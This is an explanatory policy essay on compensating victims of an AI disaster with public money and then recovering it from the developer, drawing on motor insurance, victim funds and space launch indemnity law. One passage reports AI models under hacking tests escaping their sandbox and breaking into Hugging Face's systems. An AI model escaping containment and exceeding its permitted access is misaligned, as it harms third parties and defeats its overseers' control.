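# Pay-and-recover: compensating victims of an AI catastrophe first, then recovering the money from the developer

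## What pay-and-recover is and why it is considered for AI

Pay-and-recover divides the cost of a disaster between the public and whoever caused it. The state compensates the victims first, without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault, and then claims the money back from the party at fault if that party behaved badly enough. Versions of it exist for road accidents, oil spills and a few other hazards. For example, a fund compensates a pedestrian hit by an uninsured driver and then pursues the driver for the money. No government has set one up for AI. People consider it for AI because a failure in a widely used system could cause losses far larger than its developer, or the developer's insurers, could pay.

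Suppose a company develops an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, and hospitals and power companies use it to run their computer networks. A flaw in the agent helps to bring those networks down for nine days. Patients die, businesses fail, and the state pays the victims $40 billion. The developer turns out to have skimped on testing. Its collectable assets, meaning what the state could obtain from it after a judgment, including insurance, come to $25 billion. Taxpayers therefore bear $15 billion even if the state wins everything in court, and the full $40 billion if it loses.

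### From payment to collection

The scheme has five steps. The state pays the victims, secures a right to recover the money from the developer, decides what conduct will trigger that right, proves that conduct, and collects. If any step fails, the public is left with the cost.

The money for the first step would come from a public backstop, a government promise to pay catastrophic losses above what developers and their insurers cover. An indemnity is a promise to bear another party's liability. If a court ordered the developer to pay the hospitals' patients, the Treasury would pay instead. Victims might notice little difference between the two, but under an indemnity with no right to recover, the developer would never have to repay the Treasury, however it had behaved.

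A government could also deal with bad conduct at the payment stage through an exclusion, a term that withdraws cover for certain conduct so that the backstop pays nothing. If the terms excluded any developer that had deliberately switched off its agent's safety controls, the patients would get nothing from the fund, even though they had no part in that decision. Exclusions also lead to litigation. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. The insurers relied on an exclusion for acts of war, with about $1.4 billion at stake, and the parties did not settle until January 2024, more than six years after the attack. Merck had the money to wait that long, which most bereaved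 families and small clinics do not.

After compensating victims, the state needs a legal basis for recovering the money from the developer. One is subrogation, in which the state takes over the victim's own claim, with all its weaknesses. If a patient's family had signed away its right to sue the developer, the state that compensated the family could not sue either. The other is statutory recourse, a separate right to recover, created by legislation, that need not depend on the victim's claim. For example, a statute might require any developer that released an agent against the advice of its own safety testers to repay the compensation fund in full, even if the family had signed away its right to sue.

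It can also be unclear whom to pursue. A developer trains the model, but a hospital's contractor may have configured it badly and an employee may have given it a reckless instruction. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents in US law for dividing responsibility between the companies that build AI systems and those that use them. Channeling directs all liability for an accident to one party, as nuclear law does with a reactor's operator. In the hospital outage, it would make the developer liable for every claim, including those arising from the contractor's mistakes. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, favors this arrangement, arguing that developers can prevent such harm most cheaply. Current commercial practice instead limits developers' liability. OpenAI's standard business terms, as Allen reports, cap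 its liability to a business customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months.

The trigger is the conduct that the state must show before it may recover money from the developer. Lawyers rank fault by degree, and the degree a legislature chooses as the trigger determines how often the state can seek recovery.

| Degree of fault | Meaning | Example from the hospital outage |
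|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Failure to take the care a reasonable developer would have taken | The developer tested the agent on office networks but not on hospital networks, as a careful competitor would have done |
| Gross negligence | An extreme departure from reasonable care; the exact meaning varies between legal systems | The developer ran no network tests of any kind before selling the agent to hospitals |
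| Willful misconduct | Wrongdoing on purpose, or with knowledge that harm will probably follow | Executives read a test report predicting hospital outages and released the agent anyway to meet a launch date |

Victims must then prove their case, and most of the relevant records are in the developer's own files. If they win, they still have to collect the award. A developer is judgment-proof when it cannot pay a court award because the award exceeds its assets and insurance. The company in the example, with $25 billion to meet a $40 billion award, is judgment-proof for the last $15 billion. Insurance would not close a gap of that size today. Allen cites press reports that OpenAI's insurance for emerging AI risks covers up to about $300 million, less than one percent of the $40 billion award.

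### Paying victims quickly without making developers careless

Victims of a catastrophe need money soon, and they need to know that it will come. Lawsuits are bad at providing either speed or certainty. Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) argue in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that ordinary liability law will not be enough for advanced AI, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements that lawyers draft, with no expert inquiry into what went wrong. The lack of inquiry also matters for recovery, because a state that wants its $40 billion back needs somebody to find out what the developer did.

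A small incident in July 2026 gives some idea of a victim's position. OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The break-in did little damage. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI to rely on, asked for a full log of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses. Allen, writing in early September, reported that OpenAI had not agreed. Thousands of patients and shopkeepers harmed by an AI catastrophe would start from a much weaker position than Hugging Face, a technology company with lawyers and a public platform.

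Private insurance is the usual answer to slow courts, since an insurer can pay a claim and argue about responsibility later. Insurance works by pooling independent losses, so that when one warehouse burns down, the premiums paid on all the others cover it. But a defect in a widely used AI model could hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. Allen likens this to terrorism, pandemics and nuclear accidents, for which private insurers have wanted government backing, and reports that more than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies. One filing, from W.R. Berkley, bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover over an accusation alone.

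Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect the worries about insuring AI to prove exaggerated or unfounded, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should develop, as it did for cyberattacks. Allen replies that in that case a federal backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. That reply is too quick, because a backstop that never pays out can still change how developers behave while it is in place.

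Economists call this problem moral hazard: people take less care to avoid a loss when someone else will pay for it. Suppose, using invented probabilities for the hospital outage, that an extra round of testing costs $100 million and cuts the chance of the disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. On average the testing saves society $200 million (0.5 percent of $40 billion), so it is worth doing. But if the state pays every victim and never asks for the money back, the testing saves the developer nothing. Apart from any effect on its reputation, the developer is $100 million better off skipping it.

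Recovery can give the developer a financial reason to test. Suppose that skipping the test counts as fault, that running it clears the developer, and that after a disaster the state has a probability *q* of proving its case and collecting the full $25 billion. A developer that skips the test then faces an expected bill of 1 percent × $25 billion × *q*, or $250 million × *q*. Testing is cheaper whenever *q* is above 0.4. But if the legislature allows recovery only for willful misconduct, and skipping the test was merely careless, *q* is zero and the developer again has no financial reason to test.

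The case for pay-and-recover is that whether a patient's family gets paid would depend on their loss, while the developer's conduct would determine only whether the developer pays. An ordinary lawsuit ties these two decisions together. Other designs address the same problem by charging developers fees in advance according to the risk they create, as Trout proposes.

A government may not be able to convince anyone that it would stay out after an AI catastrophe and let developers and their insurers face the full cost. Trout argues that governments cannot credibly commit to withholding relief from the victims of a major disaster, or to letting a critical sector collapse, so they are exposed to the loss whether or not they have promised anything. If hospitals had lost power and people were dying, a legislature would be under enormous pressure to vote money. A developer that foresees this already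 has some of the carelessness of an insured party, without having paid a premium or accepted any conditions. If Trout is right, the realistic alternative to a formal scheme is often an improvised one, in which the state pays anyway and has no special right to recover the money. But the argument is about political incentives, and it does not establish how much a government would pay without a promise or which victims would get the money.

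Trout observes that even a government is judgment-proof against an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or its institutions. So pay-and-recover can only work for disasters that leave behind a working treasury, a court and a solvent defendant.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

No AI backstop is in force. In the United States it is still a proposal, and Allen's version is one of the more developed. Its layers are modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Each company covers the first part of a loss, the industry as a whole funds a second layer, and the federal government backs both. An industry coalition that included the insurance broker Aon and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI has suggested roughly $500 million for the first, private layer and low tens of billions for the industry's pool. With those limits, the $40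 billion disaster could well reach the federal layer. Allen wants Congress to prepare the backstop in stages, starting with a database of AI incidents, because nobody can set sensible limits without data on losses.

The federal program that covers terrorism losses would be a poor substitute. It covers a cyberattack only if the Treasury secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury in May that most cyber incidents probably could not qualify. An AI agent's failure caused by a flaw, with no terrorist involved, seems even less likely to qualify. China has gone further toward public support for insurance. Its March 2026 guidelines call for a national system of risk reserves to back specialized insurance for AI and other favored technologies, but their aim is to speed up adoption.

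The Trump administration has talked mostly about keeping developers liable. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that the government should not give AI companies a "blank check on liability", and that the best guarantee of safety was for the creators of AI to answer for what they build. He said the companies were asking for an exemption. Their requests were more mixed, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI, which fits Bessent's description. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had asked for a waiver covering only certain conversations about safety, which is much narrower than immunity from victims' claims. Bessent repeated his refusal on CNBC on September 21, saying the government could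 not absolve the companies of responsibility and take it on itself (Pringle, *Scott Bessent*, 2026).

A liability shield is a rule that stops or limits claims against a developer. Refusing one preserves those claims but doesn't itself compensate victims. In the hospital case, with no shield and no public payment, victims with $40 billion of losses would compete for $25 billion of assets. They could expect at most about 62 cents on the dollar, before legal fees and after years of waiting, and they would get nothing from the developer if they failed to establish its liability. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, who calls it unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm.

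Bessent's stated reason is that developers should bear the consequences of what they build. This is an argument against an indemnity that gives the state no right to recover the money from the developer, but it is compatible with the state paying victims first and then recovering what it paid. His reported remarks leave open who should pay when a developer can't.

The administration has not reversed itself since. On October 9 its AI task force warned developers that they must disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. The legal relief discussed in November was for a different group of companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes a discussion of how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. According to a CSIS newsletter summarized in Newsroom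 America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the task force had by November 23 recommended at least twelve months of regulatory flexibility for companies that report cyber vulnerabilities and incidents voluntarily and in good faith. In the hypothetical, that relief might spare the hospitals a regulator's penalty, but it would not affect the patients' claims against the developer or help to pay them.

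## Paying victims before fault is decided

Motor insurance in Great Britain is the closest thing to a working model of pay-and-recover. Private insurers pay most of the compensation and most claims are small, but the law has faced the same problem of injured people needing money while others argue over who should bear the loss. Only the newest rules, which Parliament wrote for self-driving cars, drop the need to show that a driver was at fault.

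### When an insurer could have refused its own customer

British drivers must carry insurance against injuring other people or damaging their property. Suppose a driver hides an old drunk-driving conviction to get a cheaper policy, then hits a cyclist and causes £500,000 of injuries. The insurer discovers the lie after the crash. It may be entitled to treat the policy as void against the driver, but section 151 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 stops it from using that defense against the cyclist. Once the cyclist has a court judgment against the driver, the insurer must pay it in full. It can then recover from the driver whatever it paid beyond what the policy required, which here is the whole £500,000.

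The same section covers drivers the policy never named. If the owner lends the car to an uninsured friend, or a thief takes it, the insurer still has to pay the people the driver injures. It can recover the money from the driver, or from a policyholder who caused or permitted the driving. Passengers who knew the car was stolen get nothing. The section limits payments for property damage to £1.2 million per accident but sets no limit on payments for injury.

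All of this happens after a court has found the driver liable. Victims have usually been able to sue the insurer directly since 2003, according to Insurance Law Monthly's *Enforcing judgments against insurers*, but they still have to show that the driver was negligent. Section 151 protects the cyclist only from disputes between the insurer and the driver. Under a similar rule for AI, the insurer would have to pay a patient's family even if the developer had hidden failed safety tests when it applied for insurance, but the family would first have to win a lawsuit about the design of an AI agent.

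The protection also has gaps. In *EUI v Bristol Alliance* (2012), a driver had deliberately crashed into a building, and his policy excluded deliberate damage. The Court of Appeal held that motorists must insure every use of their vehicles, but that insurers may limit their cover in any way the 1988 Act does not forbid. Claims Magazine (2015) called the ruling "bizarre". If a legislature required AI developers to buy insurance without specifying what the policies must cover, insurers could likewise exclude the worst conduct.

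A right to recover compensation can even be used against victims. A judgment published by The National Archives concerns a young man who was hurt in a car after letting an uninsured person drive it. The insurer told his mother that any compensation would be "rendered meaningless", because he had permitted the driving and would have to pay the money back. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2011 that national law could not automatically cancel a victim's compensation in this way. Hospitals in the AI outage could be in the same position, since they lost money but had also let the agent run on their networks. An AI statute would need to specify whom the state may recover money from, and exclude customers who merely used the product.

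### When there is no insurer

If the driver is uninsured or can't be found, the victim can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), founded in 1946. The Department for Transport's *Review of the Uninsured and Untraced Drivers’ Agreements* explains that motor insurers must belong to the MIB and pay for it. They pay through a levy that, according to MIB's *2025 Business Plan* (2025), adds to honest motorists' premiums.

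The Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) pays under agreements with the government. A victim of an uninsured driver sues the driver and normally names the MIB as an additional defendant. Under the *Uninsured Drivers Agreement* (2015), the MIB pays if the driver has not paid a judgment in full within seven days of the date when the victim could enforce it. If the case settles before judgment, the victim must assign to the MIB the right to pursue the driver, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. That right may be worth little against a driver who could not or would not buy insurance.

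Hit-and-run victims have nobody to sue, so the MIB investigates their claims itself and decides what to pay. The same problem could arise with AI if someone stripped the safeguards from a freely downloadable model, used it to attack a power company and was never identified. A public fund could still pay the victims, but it would have no one to recover the money from.

Fault matters even when the driver is uninsured. MIB's *2015 Uninsured Drivers Agreement Notes for Guidance* provide for compensation to innocent victims of "negligent uninsured drivers", so a pedestrian who stepped in front of a careful uninsured driver would have no claim.

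A government may have to pay damages for exclusions it writes into such a scheme. Claims Magazine reports that in *Delaney v Secretary of State for Transport* (2015), the Court of Appeal held the minister liable in damages for exclusions in an earlier MIB agreement that clearly left victims with less than the minimum protection the law required.

### When the car was driving itself

When a car drives itself, there may be no negligent driver, and an injured pedestrian could need years to prove a defect in the code. Under section 2 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay compensation even if nobody proves fault. This covers anyone who suffers injury or property damage, including the person in the driver's seat.

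The victim must show that the car was driving itself, meaning nobody was controlling it or needed to monitor it, and that it at least partly caused the accident. Compensation falls if victims contributed to their own injuries. A person who carelessly switched on the self-driving mode when it was unsuitable gets nothing if that alone caused the crash.

Section 4 covers accidents that result directly from software changes the policy prohibited, or from a missed update that the insured person knew or ought to have known was critical to safety. The insurer still pays the pedestrian, but can then recover the money from the insured person as far as the policy allows. The policy may also exclude the insured person's own injuries. An AI scheme could work the same way. If a developer switched off its agent's safety controls, the fund would still pay the patients, but the developer would have to repay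 the fund and would lose cover for its own losses.

Section 5 lets the insurer pursue others who may be at fault, such as the manufacturer or another motorist. Anyone who was liable to the injured person becomes liable to the insurer to the same extent. If the insurer pays a pedestrian £800,000 and wants to recover it from the manufacturer, it must prove what the pedestrian would have had to prove, for instance that the car was defective. The insurer and the manufacturer still argue over fault, but the pedestrian has already been paid. If the insurer recovers more than it paid, excluding interest, the pedestrian gets the surplus.

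The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps this arrangement, and its main change to the 2018 Act is to which vehicles are covered. The 2018 Act covers vehicles on a list kept by the transport secretary, whereas the 2024 Act will cover formally authorized vehicles whenever an authorized self-driving feature is engaged. That change is not yet in force, and the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) gives late 2027 as the date for the Act's remaining provisions. The part on permits for driverless passenger services mostly took effect on May 15, 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). Provisions on tampering with vehicle software took effect on January 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. In the meantime, operators in the pilot scheme need to have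 their vehicles on the old list and carry insurance that covers section 2.

The no-fault rule has had little or no use so far. *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), the government's official list, was still empty in May 2026. Uber and the British company Wayve began selling rides in London on September 3, but every car has a licensed driver who remains legally responsible for the journey (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). A crash in one of those cars would fall under the older rules. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that no fully driverless passenger service had launched in Europe. Britain's experience of paying first therefore comes from crashes with human drivers.

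| Situation | What the victim must show | Who pays | Whom the payer can pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer could have refused its customer | The driver was at fault | The insurer | The driver, and sometimes a policyholder who permitted the driving |
| Driver has no insurance | The driver was at fault | The MIB | The driver |
| Driver cannot be traced | The unknown driver was at fault | The MIB | The driver, if anyone later identifies him |
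| Car was driving itself | The car at least partly caused the accident | The insurer | An insured person who tampered with the software or missed a critical update; anyone else liable to the victim |

The approach in the last row is the best starting point for AI because victims have to show only what caused their loss, and the people who can investigate fault decide it.

### Opening the scheme

An AI scheme needs a rule about which events it covers, because taxpayers are unlikely to guarantee payment for every chatbot error. Motor law needs no such rule because it applies to every crash. An AI statute might require, for example, $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths from a single failure to which an AI system contributed. The word "contributed" matters because, if AI had to be the main cause, patients would wait for payment while experts divided up the blame. In the hospital outage, a contractor's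 bad configuration may also have played a part. The 2018 Act likewise covers accidents that the vehicle only partly caused.

Somebody then has to certify that the event qualifies. Leaving this to a minister is risky. The US Treasury, which certifies events for the terrorism insurance program, never certified the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. A minister deciding on an AI disaster would be committing billions in public money, perhaps while the government was promoting the company responsible. An independent accident investigator with a 30-day deadline would be a better choice, especially if the scheme opened automatically when the deadline passed without a decision. The certificate should also have no weight in the later case against the developer. Otherwise the developer would have a strong reason to contest it, and the victims would have to wait for a court.

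Legislatures can also create a scheme after the event. That avoids having to define in advance which events qualify, but nobody can rely on such a scheme beforehand, and the recovery terms have to be negotiated during a crisis.

### Proving the loss and getting money quickly

Even a no-fault scheme has to connect the victim's loss to the event. In the hospital outage, that means showing that the agent helped bring down the networks and that the outage killed a particular patient. The investigator can settle the first point once for everybody. The second is much harder to show, because some patients in intensive care would have died that week anyway.

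The US vaccine injury program handles a similar problem with a table of injuries. If a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. An AI fund could presume that the outage caused any death in an affected intensive care unit during the nine days. The fund would then pay some families whose relatives died of other causes, and the developer could fairly object to repaying that money.

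The objection matters less in the example, where generous presumptions would reduce the state's recovery only if proven losses fell below the $25 billion the developer could pay. If a court threw out $10 billion of the $40 billion in payments as unproven, the remaining $30 billion would still exceed that limit. With a smaller disaster or a richer developer, each doubtful payment could reduce what the state recovers.

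A widow needs money for the funeral and the mortgage within weeks, long before anyone can value her claim. A fund could send $100,000 to each bereaved family within 30 days, on proof of identity and of a death in an affected hospital. For 1,000 deaths, this would cost $100 million, or 0.25 percent of the $40 billion, so a few mistaken payments would hardly matter. Injuries that may get worse need a different arrangement. MIB's *Untraced Drivers Agreement* provides for provisional compensation, with further compensation later, an idea borrowed from the courts. A patient with possible brain damage would receive a sum now on the assumption that the damage does not develop, and could claim more if it does.

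Under section 5 of the 2018 Act, the insurer's claim arises only when a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed what it owes the victim. That rule is sensible for one crash, but if an AI statute copied it, the state could spend years settling the claims of hundreds of thousands of patients and businesses before it could sue for the full amount. Meanwhile, the developer could spend or move its assets. The statute could instead let the state claim interim payments back from the developer as soon as it makes them.

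### Accepting payment and giving up the right to sue

A fund can let people who accept its money still sue, or it can make them choose between the money and a lawsuit. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund is the best-known example of one that made them choose. Congress created it less than two weeks after the attacks of 2001, largely to protect the airlines from ruin. Victims did not have to prove anyone was at fault, but those who applied gave up the right to sue over their losses, except against people who had knowingly taken part in the terrorism.

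About 97 percent of the eligible families of the dead took part in the original fund. By the time it finished its work in 2004, it had paid about $7 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people who were injured. Awards for a death averaged about $2.1 million and ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million, because they depended partly on what the victim would have earned. Fewer than a hundred families sued the airlines and others instead, and the last of their wrongful-death cases settled in 2011, ten years after the attacks.

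The participation rate is good evidence that bereaved people will take prompt, certain money over a lawsuit. It is weaker evidence that they were content with the bargain, because Congress had also made suing less attractive by limiting the airlines' liability to their insurance cover. The main culprits were also terrorists, and families who believed that a company had knowingly released a dangerous agent might care more about a trial. More of them might then refuse to waive their right to sue.

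For pay-and-recover, the wording of the waiver matters as much as whether there is one. If a family gave up its claim outright, a state relying on subrogation could have no claim to bring. The MIB avoids this problem by having the victim hand the claim over to the bureau, which can then use it. Statutory recourse also avoids the problem.

Forcing victims to choose is easier to defend if the fund pays in full, and a capped fund may not do that. Congress reopened the September 11th fund in 2011 for people with later illnesses, and the money ran short. In February 2019 its administrator announced cuts of 50 percent to pending awards and 70 percent to later ones. Congress voted more money that July. The cap on property damage in section 151 is harsher on late claimants. Once the insurer has paid £1.2 million under the policy for damage in the accident, the next property owner gets nothing from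 it. A capped AI fund would have to hold money back for people whose losses emerge slowly, or it would favor whoever filed first.

Suppose the AI fund had a cap of $30 billion, and that $12 billion of the $40 billion in losses came from deaths and injuries and $28 billion from businesses. Paying the death and injury claims in full would leave $18 billion for the businesses, or about 64 cents on the dollar. If the businesses had waived their right to sue, they would bear the remaining $10 billion themselves. If they had kept that right, and both they and the state won in court, they would compete with the state's $30 billion claim for the developer's $25 billion.

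| Who has priority | Businesses collect | State collects | Public cost after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state | $0 | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| Neither (equal shares) | $6.25 billion | $18.75 billion | $11.25 billion |
| The businesses | $10 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |

A legislature that wants to keep the promise to pay victims first would choose the bottom row and accept the extra cost. Whichever row it prefers, it has to write the order into the statute before the disaster, because afterwards each group will lobby for an order that favors it.

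### Proposals for AI compensation funds

Legal scholars have proposed several funds of this kind, though mostly for smaller harms than a $40 billion outage. In *Who Foots the Bill?* (2025), Tran proposes state-backed no-fault compensation for people harmed in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Existing sandboxes leave the cost with the companies. The European Union makes them fully liable for damage to third parties, and Utah disclaims state liability for losses from its AI program. Tran argues that a government that supervises an experiment shares responsibility for it and should share the cost. The proposal is modeled on vaccine injury programs.

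The argument is persuasive for sandboxes, but a sandbox also makes it harder for the state to recover the money. As Tran points out, it is difficult to show that a company was at fault when it was following relaxed rules that the regulator had approved. The case for shared responsibility is weaker outside a sandbox. If a developer released its agent without official supervision, the government had no part in the experiment, so only the victims' need can justify public payment.

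A proposal built around the EU's AI Act would charge the industry instead. Companies that provide AI systems classed as high-risk would pay into a fund, and distributors would pay for providers based outside the EU. Anyone physically or psychologically injured by such a system could claim without proving that it was defective. One official would decide simple claims, and a panel of three would decide difficult ones. The fund might then be able to seek repayment from whoever was liable under ordinary law, so this is the academic proposal closest to pay-and-recover. But it would leave property damage and business losses to the courts, so the shops and power companies in the example would get nothing from the fund. A general-purpose agent might also fall outside the high-risk class until a hospital put it to a high-risk use, which could add a new dispute over classification.

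Neither design deals with victims abroad. If the same agent took down hospitals in four countries, a fund for residents of the developer's home country would exclude most of the patients, while a fund for everyone would make domestic taxpayers compensate foreigners. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) identifies features of nuclear, environmental and financial regimes that might carry over, including pooled funds, channeling, and strict liability, which applies without proof of fault. Tran does not propose a specific institution, judging agreement between rival governments on binding rules too unlikely. Tran also raises the harder question of whether national schemes can justify public compensation. Vaccination protects people who never get the vaccine, which helps to justify public compensation for the few it injures, but many commercial AI products offer the public no comparable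 benefit, and their developers keep the profits.

### Where the comparison with motoring breaks down

Motor insurers can pay first because they handle many small, similar losses. In 2025 they paid £11.9 billion on 2.5 million claims, according to Insurance Age's *Motor claims hit £11.9bn in 2025* (2026), or about £4,800 per claim, much of it for damaged vehicles. Insurers can set next year's premiums from this year's claims. At $1.35 to the pound, the $40 billion outage would cost about two and a half times as much as all those claims, and the losses would occur within nine days. Insurers would have no series of earlier outages to price it from, and claims handlers would have no established figures for what each kind of loss was worth.

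The losses would also differ in kind from those the 2018 Act covers, which are death, injury and damage to property. A shop that lost a week's sales because the power company's computers failed has suffered none of these. Such losses could make up most of the $40 billion, and motor law offers no model for paying them. A legislature would have to decide whether to cover them, and in the example $28 billion could depend on that decision.

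The larger difference is that drivers must carry insurance, while AI developers generally don't have to. Compulsory insurance gives most crash victims a solvent company to claim from, so the MIB handles only the exceptions and can spread their cost over millions of premiums. An AI levy would have far fewer payers. If five developers, including the one that caused the disaster, shared a $40 billion loss equally, each would owe $8 billion. Even if the state first took that company's $25 billion, the other four would each owe $3.75 billion for a failure they had no part in.

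A legislature could require AI developers to carry insurance too, but it can't make insurers offer enough. Even the industry coalition's $500 million first layer would cover only a little over 1 percent of the losses from the hospital outage, so an AI fund would have to pay almost every victim itself.

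## Deciding what a developer's misconduct does to the public cover

Suppose the state has promised to cover losses above the developer's insurance, and an investigation finds that the developer's executives expected hospital outages and released the agent anyway. A legislature can choose one of three rules for such misconduct. The state can refuse to pay, which leaves victims with only the developer to claim from. It can pay and recover the money from the developer, or it can pay and bear the loss.

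The table assumes that every claim against the developer succeeds and ignores legal costs.

| What the state does | Victims receive | Victims' unpaid losses | Developer pays | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to pay | $25 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion | $0 |
| Pays and recovers | $40 billion | $0 | $25 billion | $15 billion |
| Pays and bears the loss | $40 billion | $0 | $0 | $40 billion |

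The developer pays the same in the first two rows, so refusing cover only moves the $15 billion shortfall from taxpayers to patients and businesses. It may even punish the developer less, because thousands of separate claimants are less able to fund and sustain a lawsuit than a government is.

US law already contains versions of the first and third options, in space launch and defense contracting.

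### Refusing to pay: commercial space launch

A company normally needs a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to launch a rocket from the United States. The agency estimates the largest loss it can reasonably expect the launch to cause, and the company must show that it can pay that much, usually by buying insurance. The requirement for claims by third parties, people who have no part in the launch, is capped at $500 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

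Above that, section 50915 of title 51 of the U.S. Code, *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, lets the federal government pay up to another $1.5 billion per launch, in 1989 dollars. A space lawyer's post on Ground Based Space Matters, *U.S. Space Launch and Reentry “Indemnification”*, gives an older estimate of $2.7 billion for the limit after inflation. Even if the limit has since reached $4 billion, that is a tenth of the losses in the hospital outage.

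The transportation secretary cannot pay any part of a claim that results from the licensee's willful misconduct. If managers launched a rocket knowing it would probably fall on a town, the townspeople could claim only from the company and its insurers. Insurers commonly refuse to cover harm a policyholder causes on purpose, so the townspeople could lose the private cover as well. The federal cover would remain if the managers had merely been careless.

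Unlike the statute, the FAA's rule, 14 CFR § 440.19(b), bars payment for willful misconduct "by the party seeking payment". The difference matters because the cover also protects the launch company's customers, contractors and subcontractors. If the launch company ignored a known fault and the townspeople sued an engine supplier that knew nothing about it, the statute would bar payment because the launch company, as licensee, caused the harm through willful misconduct. The rule would allow payment because the supplier did nothing willful. If instead the supplier had faked its test results and the launch company was innocent, the statute would allow payment and the rule would bar it.

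An agency cannot authorize a payment that a statute forbids, so the statute should prevail in the first case. It is less clear whether the FAA may refuse a payment in the second case, where the statute has no exclusion. An AI law would raise the same question about a developer, a cloud company and the contractor that configured the agent, so it should specify whose misconduct counts.

Congress also might not provide the money. The government pays only if Congress has appropriated funds in advance or passes a new law to provide them. Once a court determination indicates that liability may exceed the required insurance, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. The Senate must consider the plan within 60 days of session and can debate it for at most ten hours. The section sets no deadline for the House, and either chamber can reject the plan. Ground Based Space Matters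 therefore argues that this is not a true indemnity, and suggests that Congress might decline to pay for an accident caused by a foreign launch company. In the hospital case, families would have to wait for a court and then for Congress, even if the developer had done nothing willful.

The launch cover also has an expiry date, which Congress has repeatedly extended. In December 2024 SpaceNews reported that the final text of the annual defense bill moved it from September 2025 to September 2028. The exact date is September 30, according to a summary on the website PolicyRisk. A launch after that date can still be covered if the FAA received a complete license application in time. An AI scheme would have to decide whether cover depends on the date of the model's release or the date of the disaster, since hospitals might use the same agent for years.

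The federal cover appears never to have paid a claim. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in 2012 that no third-party claim had exceeded a private launch company's insurance, and none appears to have done so since. The FAA licensed about 676 launches and reentries from 1989 through fiscal year 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is a good safety record, but it doesn't show how officials or courts would apply the exclusion.

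The exclusion could also distort a trial. Victims often gain from proving that a company acted deliberately, since a court may then add punitive damages. Under the launch statute, that proof could cost them the federal money. The government may help the company defend itself, yet it saves money if the company is found to have acted willfully. If the families' lawyers in the hospital case found an email in which an executive accepted the risk, they would have a reason to keep it out of the trial. Under pay-and-recover, the email could not reduce the families' payments, so the lawyers could give it to the state.

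### NASA's option to exclude negligence

NASA may go further than the FAA. It can promise to indemnify a company that uses one of its space vehicles against third-party claims that the company's insurance does not pay. *Insurance and indemnification*, section 20138 of title 51 of the U.S. Code, allows NASA to limit this promise to claims that do not result from the company's "actual negligence or willful misconduct". NASA can decide whether to include that limit in each agreement, whereas the transportation secretary must exclude claims that result from willful misconduct. NASA may also pay from uncommitted research and development money, so it need not wait for Congress to approve a compensation plan.

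If victims could win only by proving negligence, a public cover that excluded negligence would leave little to cover. The cover would not apply if the hospital patients proved that the developer was careless, and the developer would owe them nothing if they failed to prove it.

The promise is worth more under strict liability, because even a careful developer can then owe damages. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm by declaring the development of frontier AI models abnormally dangerous. The bill addresses lawsuits, not indemnities. Combined with NASA's wording, it would deny victims of careless developers the public cover that victims of careful developers would get, even if their injuries were just as bad.

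### Paying and bearing the loss: defense contracts

Some defense contractors keep most of their cover even after willful misconduct. The Anti-Deficiency Act bars federal agencies from signing open-ended indemnities unless Congress expressly permits them, as the National Law Review explains. Congress made an exception for contracts that help the national defense in Public Law 85-804, which President Eisenhower put into effect with *Executive Order 10789* (1958). President Nixon amended the order in 1971 so that indemnities against "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks could exceed the money Congress had appropriated. The amended order expressly covers losses from a contractor's negligence.

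The standard contract clause, number 52.250-1, is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804*.

| Paragraph | Effect |
|---|---|
| (a) | Defines the "principal officials" whose misconduct counts |
| (b) | Covers claims by third parties, including the contractor's employees, and damage to the contractor's or the government's property |
| (c) | Limits cover to risks the contract defines as unusually hazardous or nuclear, and to losses that insurance does not pay |
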